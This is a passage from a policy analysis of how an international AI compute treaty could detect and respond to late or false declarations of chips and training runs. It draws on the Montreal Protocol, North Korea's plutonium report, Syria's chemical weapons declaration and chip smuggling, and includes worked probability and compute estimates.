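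The opposite view is that a gap in a declaration may be the main sign of a hidden run, so other members should treat it as serious from the first day. Downs and colleagues wrote about tariffs and warships, not AI, but their argument tends to support this view because they expect more cheating where keeping to a limit means giving up more. Harm could also come faster with AI, since one training run could produce the model the agreement was supposed to prevent, whereas a year's excess refrigerant adds only slightly to a problem that builds up over decades. Members might therefore want to act on a small chance of a breach. If ignoring a hidden run would do 100 times as much damage as an unnecessary inquiry, and an inquiry would prevent that damage, opening one is worthwhile whenever the chance of a hidden run is above 1 percent.

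Most verification researchers hold a third view, that a declaration is weak evidence until somebody checks it against information the declaring government does not control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the first task is to locate the chips, and the second is to confirm that nobody is using them for a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find undeclared computing clusters. If these researchers are right, a declaration filed on time deserves as much scrutiny as a late one.

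### What a late filing implies

A worked example with invented rates shows when lateness should worry anyone. Take 10,000 Parties, of which 1 percent, or 100, are hiding a breach. The other 9,900 are honest. If 10 percent of honest Parties and 30 percent of violators file late, the late filers will be 990 honest Parties and 30 violators. The chance that a particular late filer is a violator is then 30 in 1,020, or 2.9 percent. The general formula is

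P = (v × b) / (v × b + h × (1 − b))

where b is the share of Parties hiding a breach, v is the share of violators that file late, and h is the share of honest Parties that file late.

| Honest Parties that file late | Violators that file late | Late filers out of 10,000 Parties | Chance that a late filer is hiding a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 990 honest, 30 violators | 2.9% |
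| 1% | 30% | 99 honest, 30 violators | 23% |
| 10% | 5% | 990 honest, 5 violators | 0.5% |

When honest Parties almost always file on time, a late filing is a real warning, even though violators behave exactly as before. If violators prefer to file false reports on time, a late filing is slight evidence of innocence, lowering the chance of a breach from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

Late filing by compliant members also limits what anyone can infer from a late declaration. If 10 percent of compliant members filed late, a late declaration would imply only about a 9 percent chance of a breach, even if every violator also filed late. In the first round of transparency reports under the Paris Agreement, 40 percent of the Parties that had to report were late. If compliant members were late at that rate, the chance would be at most 2.5 percent. An AI agreement would probably have the same problem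 in its first years, when its members would be new to filing such forms.

The answer depends just as much on how common cheating is. If 10 percent of Parties were hiding a breach instead of 1 percent, the 2.9 percent in the first row of the table would rise to 25 percent. Two governments could agree about how honest and dishonest Parties behave and still disagree about Veldia because one expects more cheating.

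Continued silence after a reminder is stronger evidence of a breach than a missed deadline. Suppose a reminder brings in reports from 90 percent of the honest late filers but only 40 percent of the violators. Of the original 1,020 late filers, 99 honest Parties and 18 violators would remain, so about 15 percent of those still silent would be in breach. The reminder works as a test because answering it takes an honest office little effort. It would fail where honest offices cannot answer, such as when their government is at war.

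These calculations cannot detect a false declaration that arrives on time. Weapons treaties are a better guide to that problem because their members have more to gain by hiding something.

### North Korea's plutonium report

In December 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks such states' nuclear material, but its agreement with North Korea took effect only on 10 April 1992. North Korea filed its first report 24 days later. The IAEA told the UN Security Council that this report listed a nearly finished plant where North Korea had extracted a small quantity of plutonium in 1990.

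IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors then checked North Korea's declaration that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation. They sampled the plutonium and the leftover liquid waste, which should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel. From July 1992 it became clear that they did neither. The IAEA told North Korea that it could not rule out additional plutonium, whether "grams or kilograms".

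According to a United Nations document, American satellite images also showed two structures missing from the report, of a type that usually holds nuclear waste. The authorities had apparently tried to disguise them. IAEA officials briefly visited two sites in September 1992. One was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, they saw only the above-ground part of a military building, which later information suggested had an underground level.

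In February 1993 the IAEA formally asked to inspect two sites and to see more records. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from another country. The IAEA replied that military status did not exempt a site. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. On 1 April, about 11 months after the first report, the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance.

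A committee that watched only for missed deadlines would have had no case against this declaration. North Korea had earlier taken more than six years after joining the treaty to accept inspections, and that delay might have raised suspicion. The declaration was probably false, but it was still useful because it committed North Korea to one operation, one date and one batch of fuel, which inspectors could test. Satellite images alone would have shown two unexplained buildings, and the government could have called them barracks.

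The IAEA's board found that North Korea had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It never found that the country had made extra plutonium. Kyoto's enforcement branch used similar reasoning against Greece. Under an AI agreement, a refusal to let inspectors into a data centre would be much easier to prove than a hidden training run. The accused state would probably raise familiar objections too, since some data centres do military work and much of the evidence about them would come from a rival's intelligence services.

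### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria's case shows how long a false declaration can last even when it is widely suspected. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 and filed its first declaration within about six weeks of the convention taking effect there. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Other states destroyed the declared chemicals that were shipped out of the country in 2014.

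Officially, the programme was over, but according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014 and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

Honest mistakes could explain some gaps in the declaration Syria compiled during its civil war, but not the attacks that followed. Chemical weapons were used in three attacks in March 2017, about three years after Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. In July 2020 the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored those weapons. Syria completed none of the steps the council had requested, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended several of its rights.

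Bashar al-Assad's government kept filing throughout. Syria also had to send the OPCW a monthly report on the destruction of its arsenal. It had sent at least 138 by spring 2026, well over 100 of them before Assad fell in December 2024. This matches the last row of the probability table, where the violator keeps filing its reports.

The inspectors made much faster progress after the government changed. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the new government promised to help them. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026, its teams had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might belong in the declaration. That month they found a large cache of undeclared weapons, with dozens of munitions, along with thousands of pages of documents.

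The convention's members rewarded this cooperation before Syria's declaration was complete. In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, citing a significant change in circumstances (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The new government added 42 of the bombs to its declaration, and in August inspectors verified that it had destroyed them. *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that these bombs were unfilled and that Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents.

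The search continues, and Syria's state news agency reported that in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

For more than a decade, outsiders could show that Syria's declaration was incomplete but could not find most of what was missing. The Montreal Protocol's members had a similar problem with CFC-11, which scientists detected in the air before anyone could trace its source. Inspectors found the bombs in Syria only because the new government cooperated, and an AI agreement cannot count on a change of government.

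A cooperative government can look suspicious. In late May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for Syria's latest monthly report, even though the new authorities were then helping its inspectors search. Earlier in the year, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Anyone who judged the new government and its predecessor by their paperwork alone could easily have trusted the wrong one.

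### Late forms under the same convention

Routine late filing is also common under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members must file annual declarations about chemical plants that handle certain substances with commercial uses. In 2007 the executive council asked members to file on time, and the OPCW still publishes regular updates on who does. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) covers 2024, and the next update covers January to May 2025. OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities* (2025) tracks declarations about what plants expected to do in 2026. The OPCW handles Syria separately, through an Office of Special Missions that sends teams into the country.

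A late declaration can therefore mean different things even within one treaty. A late list of factories usually concerns ordinary industry, where many offices have to collect data from many companies. But a government declaring a weapons stockpile knows what it owns and may badly want to keep it.

AI declarations could resemble either, depending largely on the threshold. The MIRI draft's low threshold for registering chips would cover many small owners new to such paperwork. Honest owners might well file late more than 10 percent of the time, so a missing form would be weak evidence of a hidden run. Notices of runs above 10²⁶ operations would come from a few rich companies that plan their computing months ahead. If they filed late only 1 percent of the time, a missed deadline would deserve a quick and serious inquiry. A threshold low enough to catch every worrying run would also require thousands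 of forms whose lateness would not indicate a hidden run.

The size of an error in the declared figures is a poor guide to whether it was honest. A clerk who counts eight-chip servers as single chips, for example, understates a cluster by a factor of eight. A better test is to check whether other records explain the discrepancy. Sales invoices and server logs would quickly reveal the clerk's mistake, but in North Korea's case further inspection only deepened the contradictions.

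### What could play the part of air measurements

The IAEA distinguishes between a correct declaration, which accurately describes whatever it lists, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Inspectors at a declared data centre can test whether Veldia's figures for that site are correct, but they cannot learn there whether Veldia has a second data centre.

Some of the strongest proposals would check whether a declaration is correct. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure hardware attached to AI chips that could confirm how many operations a training run used, how much data went into it and how many parameters the model had. Inspectors could then match every publicly available model to a verified run. If all of them matched, no published model could have come from a hidden run, which would make a large hidden run less likely.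 But the method cannot account for unpublished models, and it gives no information about data centres without the hardware, where a government would presumably carry out any run it wanted to hide.

Electricity records could provide a simpler check, much as the liquid waste did in North Korea. Suppose a Veldian developer declares 5,000 chips running for 60 days, and each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The run should use about 10,080 megawatt-hours. If the power company sold the site 20,000 megawatt-hours in that time, the declared run would account for only about half. Inspectors could then ask whether another customer's servers in the same building used the rest or the developer left some chips out.

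Checking that a declaration is complete is harder. Anyone could sample the air for CFC-11, but a training run gives off heat only where it takes place, and no distant station can measure the world's total computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several partial substitutes for this kind of monitoring.

| Possible evidence | Closest environmental equivalent | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
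| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and infrared images | Air measurements | A large data centre missing from the register | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Records tracing chips from owner to owner | Importers' and exporters' figures | Chips that left the factory but appear in no declaration | Resales without records |
| Documents from suppliers of specialised data centre equipment | The Multilateral Fund's second set of data | A site that bought the equipment but declared no chips | Depends on suppliers keeping and sharing records |
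| Checks of a building's design | None | Rooms that could hold undeclared chips | Requires access |
| Inspections of suspected sites | None without the government's invitation | Whether a suspicion is right | Someone must first know where to look |
| Whistleblowers | None | Runs that leave little outside trace | Depends on people willing to take risks |

Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many smaller clusters. That makes searching for large buildings less effective, but insiders and chip records could still expose such a run.

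These sources also produce false alarms. One of the two sites that IAEA officials visited in North Korea in September 1992 was innocent, and in Syria the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations by the time it judged that at least four could be declarable. An imperfect check would still help. Suppose satellite analysts flag 80 percent of violators and 2 percent of honest Parties. Among the 10,000 Parties in the earlier example, they would flag 80 violators and 198 honest ones, so a flagged Party would have a 29 percent chance of hiding a breach.

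At the original rates of 10 and 30 percent, a Party that was both flagged and late would have a 55 percent chance of being dishonest. Lateness would therefore be useful when combined with the images, even though it meant little by itself. This assumes that honest Parties with slow offices are no more likely than other honest Parties to trigger a false alarm. That may be wrong, because a country that keeps poor records will also find it harder to explain an unfamiliar building.

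### How accurate the chip count would need to be

Tracking chips from the factory is the most promising equivalent of customs records, because few companies make the most advanced ones. In principle, an inspector could add up every chip sold, subtract those that owners have declared or scrapped, and investigate the rest. How well this works depends on how few unaccounted-for chips would matter.

The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would take to complete a run in 90 days. It compares that number with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, and treats all the chips as roughly alike.

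| Size of the run | Chips needed | Share of the world's leading AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ operations, above which the MIRI draft bans training | About 325 | 0.0016% |
| 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold | About 3,250 | 0.016% |
| 10²⁶ operations, California's and New York's threshold | About 32,500 | 0.16% |

No treaty keeps accounts this precise. Under the Montreal Protocol, 99 percent of reported exports have a named destination. If a chip register accounted for the same share of chips, the missing 1 percent would still contain about six times as many chips as a run of 10²⁶ operations needs. Epoch AI could not trace the owners of 4.5 million chips, nearly 140 times as many as that run needs. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work.

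Counting chips could therefore reveal a large diversion, such as a country holding hundreds of thousands more than it declared, but it could not rule out a single hidden run. It would work better as a source of leads. For example, a shipment of 3,000 chips that disappears between a seller and a buyer is a tiny error in the world total but easy to see in the two companies' records.

### What smuggled chips add to the problem

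Smuggling already makes sales records less reliable. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), it was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China through smuggling.

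In Nvidia's defence, Huang (2026) wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. This could be true even if the chips ended up in China, because a manufacturer's records are much more reliable for its own sales than for what its customers do next. Nvidia has developed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but Huang also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone and that it would take cooperation with governments.

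Nobody has published a reliable total for diverted chips, and *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) treats the number as one of the questions still open after the hearing. An AI agreement that built its first register from sales records would therefore have the wrong location for an unknown number of chips, even before anyone had broken the new rules. American lawmakers also worry about Chinese companies using restricted chips remotely. In that case, a declaration could give a chip's owner and location correctly without revealing who was training a model on it.

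Smuggling also makes a missing declaration weaker evidence of a hidden run. Suppose a company in Veldia buys smuggled chips and uses them only for permitted work, such as running a customer service system. It has a strong motive not to declare them, because doing so would expose its supplier and it could lose future deliveries. If three owners were hiding chips for this reason for every one hiding a forbidden run, even proof that an owner hid chips deliberately would imply only a 25 percent chance of a forbidden run.

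Under a treaty like the MIRI draft, the company would still be in breach, since it must declare the chips whatever it does with them. The other members would have good reason to care, because an undeclared cluster used to answer customers' questions this year could be used to train a model next year. But they would need evidence from the machines or the people who run them to accuse Veldia of anything worse than an incomplete register.

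## Ways for an AI agreement to handle faulty declarations

Published AI proposals describe in detail what Parties would declare and how inspectors could check it, but most contain little about what should happen when a declaration is late or wrong. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what would trigger a response to a violation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would have governments report their own hardware but leaves the rules for outside investigators to later negotiation. The MIRI draft has deadlines for answering accusations and a list of sanctions, but no separate procedure for a chip register that is merely late. Most rules for handling faulty declarations therefore have to be inferred from older treaties.

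### Before or after the run

The MIRI draft requires a report before a large training run starts, so that inspectors can refuse the run. Under the EU's rule, a company does not need permission, but it must give notice before training if it can reasonably foresee that its model will reach the threshold, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

An agreement could instead have developers report after training, when they have measured figures rather than forecasts. The Montreal Protocol works this way, and a country that uses too much refrigerant one year can cut back the next. Cutting back later can't make up for a dangerous model, because its developer can copy it as soon as training ends. This is a strong reason to require notice before training starts.

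An advance notice can become inaccurate when plans change. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would approve a set of small changes beforehand, and the developer would report each one it made. The draft's main text does not require a final count of operations. An agreement could add a final report with that count, due perhaps 30 days after the run ends, so that staff could compare it with the advance notice. A final report with no advance notice would show that the developer had failed to file one, and if staff had only the notice, they would know to ask whether the run was still going.

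If an agreement requires two documents, both can be late. A developer might also give a low forecast and later claim that the excess was unexpected. To prevent this, the agreement could require developers to stop at the declared total until they have filed an amended notice.

### Fixed dates or events

The MIRI draft's chip register is due at least every 90 days whatever happens, so anyone can see when one is missing. But the absence of a training-run notice may mean only that there was nothing to report, as with import-ban notices under the Basel Convention.

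Some reports will still have to be due when an event happens rather than on a fixed date. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, which can happen at any time. Notices of chip transfers would also come too late if they were due only at the end of the quarter.

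An agreement could combine periodic and event-based reporting by adding a line to the quarterly register on which each government lists every run above the threshold or enters zero. This is an inference from the Basel record, not a published proposal. A government hiding a run would then have to make a false statement, whereas under a purely event-based rule it could say nothing. Some governments would enter zero without asking their companies, and others would leave the line blank. An online form could catch the blanks, but it should be compulsory, because about 45 percent of the Montreal Protocol's Parties don't use the one that treaty provides, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

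It would also help to collect reports from more than one source. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that those responsible for AI hardware report their computation to both their national authorities and an international agency. If the data centres' reports arrived but the government's summary did not, the most likely explanation would be a slow ministry.

### What 240 filings a year would involve

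If an AI agreement had 60 Parties and each filed four chip registers a year, there would be 240 filings. At the Montreal Protocol's late-filing rate of about 11 percent, roughly 26 of them would be late. Queries about accuracy would add to the caseload. The table also uses two other rates from the Montreal Protocol. In the reports for 2023, 15 of 198 Parties left cells blank, and in those for 2024, 16 Parties' figures suggested a possible breach.

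| Matter | Share of filings | Per year | Per meeting, with two meetings a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late | 11% | 26 | 13 |
| Blank cells | 7.6% | 18 | 9 |
| Figures that suggest a breach | 8% | 19 | 10 |

Some filings would appear in more than one row, but a committee could easily face 25 to 30 matters at each meeting. In July 2025 the Montreal committee needed two days for its agenda for the first time since 2015. An AI committee's first few years would also be harder. If 40 percent of filings were late, as in the first round of Paris transparency reports, 96 registers would be late each year.

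The delay would matter more than the length of the agenda. If a Party missed a deadline just after one meeting, the committee would not consider its case for six months, and two more registers would have been due by then. In that time, about 160 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit.

Starting the day after the deadline, a permanent technical staff could send reminders, ask what blank cells mean and compare each register with the previous one. A sudden eightfold drop, for example, would suggest that a clerk had counted servers instead of chips. The staff could also match the sender's and receiver's records of each transfer. If 90 percent of the 26 late registers arrived within weeks, as under the Montreal Protocol, only two or three would need the committee's attention.

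Even a permanent staff can fall behind, as the Ozone Secretariat does when late reports arrive just before the annual meeting. An AI agreement could avoid this rush by staggering its deadlines so that 20 Parties file each month, with about two of them late. But a chip moved between two countries with different filing dates could then appear in both countries' registers or in neither, so the staff would need the transfer notices to reconcile the registers.

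### Who opens a case

An AI agreement could open cases automatically, as the Paris Agreement does, or let officials decide whether to open them, as the Basel Convention does. The MIRI draft relies mainly on governments to open them. Any Party could raise a concern about another and, if the answer did not settle it, ask the Executive Council for help. The Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could also act on its own staff's analysis.

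Governments might complain about each other more readily under an AI agreement than under environmental treaties, because a rival's hidden training run could threaten their own security. But they would probably still overlook an ally's failure to submit a register. An automatic rule like the one in the Paris Agreement would avoid this favouritism.

Automatic cases may draw attention away from serious ones, since only about one in seven of the first Paris cases concerned a missing emissions inventory. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by having staff open a file when a Party misses a deadline, instead of starting a case before the committee. The staff would refer the file to the committee only if reminders failed or other evidence contradicted the Party. A published rule could then rank the cases by the number of chips involved, how long the Party had been silent and the strength of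 the outside evidence. The staff would still have some discretion, because they would have to judge that evidence.

Automatic files would also do nothing about a violator who filed false registers on time. Random audits could help. If inspectors audited one register in ten, they would carry out 24 audits a year, and a Party that filed eight false registers over two years would have a 57 percent chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.9⁸). But audits would not reveal undeclared clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as a separate problem from undeclared uses of declared clusters, and an agreement would need a separate budget to search for them.

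### Late forms and unexplained gaps

An AI agreement could handle late forms separately from unexplained gaps, as the OPCW does with late industrial declarations and the gaps in Syria's declaration. If a country's chip register is late but complete and agrees with other records, the staff can note the delay and close the file. If sellers shipped 3,000 chips to a country and no register lists them, investigators should take over, even if the country filed on time.

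Some gaps are too small to justify an investigation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system meant to detect "many" advanced chips at undeclared locations, rather than every one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes excluding as much hardware as possible that cannot support a large run, to save inspectors work and spare people who are very unlikely to cause harm.

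A violator could exploit such tolerance by splitting a large cluster into small ones. Eleven omissions of 30 chips each add up to 330 chips, enough to complete 10²⁴ operations in 90 days if linked together. Satellites would be little help in finding them, because even 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The staff should therefore add up each Party's small gaps over time.

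### Estimating the computing power of an undeclared data centre

When a Party supplies no figures for a site, the staff could assign a deliberately high estimate and let the Party challenge it. The MIRI draft contains two related rules. It treats unauthorised AI development that exceeds the draft's training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and it requires chips to be switched off if the technical body cannot verify how their owner is using them. Unlike Kyoto's adjustments, neither rule supplies a missing number. The EU offers a precedent for the challenge. According to Quinn Emanuel, a company there can submit evidence against the classification of its model as a systemic risk.

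Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁵ operations, the strict limit in one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A whistleblower reports an undeclared data centre in Veldia. The electricity company confirms that the site has a 2.8-megawatt connection, which went live 90 days ago. Satellites would probably have missed a site this small, since they become unreliable at detecting data centres below about 10 megawatts.

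A middle estimate would assume that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. The cautious estimate uses 1 kilowatt per chip, Koopmanschap and Barten's approximate figure, which gives 2,800 chips. It also uses 50 percent utilisation, the rate in an optimistic calculation by Scher and colleagues. Assuming H100s, the result is

2,800 × 989 trillion × 0.5 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations

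Veldia has 30 days to reply. It produces invoices for 2,000 chips, and then hourly meter readings showing that the machines ran for only the last 45 days.

| Estimate | Chips | Utilisation | Days | Operations | Above the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle | 2,000 | 40% | 90 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Cautious | 2,800 | 50% | 90 | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Cautious, after the invoices | 2,000 | 50% | 90 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | No |
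| Cautious, after the meter readings | 2,000 | 50% | 45 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | No |

The final figure shows that, on these assumptions, the site could not have completed a forbidden run by itself. Veldia still broke the rules by not registering the site, and would have to register it now. If Veldia had not replied, the cautious estimate would have stood. The Montreal committee similarly decided in 2025 that HFC baseline data some Parties had submitted before ratifying the Kigali Amendment would become official unless those Parties responded by 1 September.

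An estimate of what the chips could have done would help to decide how thoroughly inspectors should examine the site and whether the chips should stay off in the meantime, but it would not prove that anyone trained a model on them. A Kyoto adjustment had a more direct effect because it raised a country's emissions total, which counted against its limit. A limit on training applies to single runs, so there is no national total to adjust.

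Cautious estimates may punish poor record-keepers. An earthquake in Vanuatu in 2024 destroyed some importers' records, and the Montreal committee accepted the country's revised baseline without all the invoices. An AI agreement could likewise accept evidence from outside the data centre, such as the seller's invoices, the electricity company's readings or a count of the chips by inspectors. It could also treat the estimate as grounds for an inspection but not for a fine, although an honest owner might still lose several weeks' use of the machines.

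Using the middle estimate would be more lenient, but it would reward concealment. An owner whose site had performed 9 × 10²⁴ operations would benefit from keeping no records and accepting an estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁴.

The cautious figure might also be too low. If the chips performed twice as many operations per kilowatt as H100s, the site's maximum would be about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Until inspectors had seen the hardware, the staff would have to assume that the site used the most efficient chips on the market.

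### How much proof a correction needs

An AI agreement could base the standard of proof for correcting a declaration on what the correction would change. The Montreal Protocol, for example, requires more evidence to correct a baseline than to correct the data for an ordinary year.

For training runs, an agreement could start from the EU's 30 percent margin of error, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says applies whatever estimation method a company uses. The agreement could accept corrections within that margin with a brief explanation, unless they moved a run across a threshold. For example, a correction from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations is only 21 percent, but it would take the model below the EU's threshold, so the developer should have to support it with server logs.

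Removing chips from the chip register should be harder than adding them. An owner who removes chips should have to show a sale record or a certificate of destruction. Someone who adds forgotten chips accepts more monitoring, and so has less reason to lie. This could change if the number of chips held began to determine how many new ones were allowed. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council cap chip production at a level that allows for replacing old chips. A country that had overstated its old chips might then claim more new ones, much as a higher baseline raises a country's limit under the Montreal Protocol.

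Strict treatment may also discourage honest correction. Suppose a company discovers 500 forgotten chips, and outsiders find only one unreported error in ten. If the company cares only about money, it will admit the mistake only if doing so costs less than a tenth of the penalty for being caught. The agreement could therefore rule out formal findings against a Party that corrects its register before anyone asks about it.

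Experience under the Montreal Protocol suggests that Parties need encouragement to be open about compliance problems. A Party can tell the committee in advance that it will be unable to comply, but the committee has set such statements aside until a breach occurs. The Ozone Secretariat suggests that discussing them earlier would bring help sooner and make Parties more open.

Leniency could let a violator escape consequences by correcting its register once it heard that inspectors were coming. The promise of leniency should therefore lapse when the staff sends a query or somebody requests an inspection. Repeated corrections of the same kind, like those from Eritrea and Zambia, should lead to a check of how the Party collects its data.

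### Keeping data confidential

Some declarations are much more sensitive than others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a full account of how a company uses its chips would contain its model weights and algorithms, which are its most valuable secrets. A list of chips and data centres would be less directly useful to a competitor, but a military might object to publishing the locations.

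An agreement could make all the data public, share them only among governments, or restrict them to technical staff. Publication would let outsiders find mistakes, but few companies or governments would accept it for training code. The MIRI draft would give the technical body's staff supervised access to code and data, log that access, and forbid inspectors to take storage devices away. It would also require the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian company might reasonably fear that its secrets would reach the governments of its largest competitors.

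Privacy-preserving verification might eventually let inspectors verify a run without seeing its contents, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists it among the tools that proposals depend on and that do not yet exist in a form suitable for governance. Until it is ready, the agreement could restrict the contents of declarations to named staff and publish only whether and when each Party filed. This would expose late filers without revealing anyone's secrets.

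Confidentiality can also delay a decision. When Armenia asked the Montreal committee to keep an importer's invoice secret, the secretariat did not circulate it before the meeting. Members would have had to request a copy and wait for a translation from Russian. They were willing to have the importer's name withheld. An AI agreement could let a Party hide names and prices but require it to show staff enough evidence to support the number it claims.

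### When silence should have consequences

The MIRI draft sets much shorter deadlines than the Montreal Protocol, which allows three months for a reply. Under the draft, a Party would have to acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a clarification.

Five days is reasonable when satellite images show an undeclared building but would be harsh for a late form, so an agreement could use two timetables. In the table, the 36 hours and five days come from the MIRI draft, and the other periods are illustrations.

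| Step | Late register | Gap supported by outside evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First contact | Reminder the day after the deadline | Written question, to acknowledge within 36 hours |
| Explanation due | Day 14 | Day 5 |
| If there is no answer | Publish the Party's name | Request an inspection |
| If silence continues or the Party refuses access | Visit its declared sites from day 30 | Refer the case to the Executive Council at once |

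Publicly naming a government would be a mild step, because it would reveal only that a document was missing, but it should not happen automatically to a government that has never seen the reminder. In 2025, 52 Parties to the Montreal Protocol had not nominated a contact for their licensing systems. The Ozone Secretariat tried to reach North Korea through its official contact, its missions in New York and Geneva, and its embassy in Bangkok before a representative attended a meeting. The AI agreement's staff should make similar efforts during the first 14 days. A war or disaster could then justify delaying publication of the government's name, but it should not delay an inspection if there is evidence of a hidden site.

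Referral should require more than a party's silence, because the possible consequences are severe. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which may include military strikes. Before any referral, technical staff should report in writing what they found and which innocent explanations they ruled out.

The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues would also have both countries verify compliance independently, partly through their intelligence services. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores what the two countries could verify together and where the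 limits lie.

An agreement could instead let an inspection go ahead unless the Council agreed to stop it. That would remove the single-country veto, but the United States and China might refuse to join on those terms. A weaker alternative would be to publish each veto, so the other Parties would know who had blocked an inspection.
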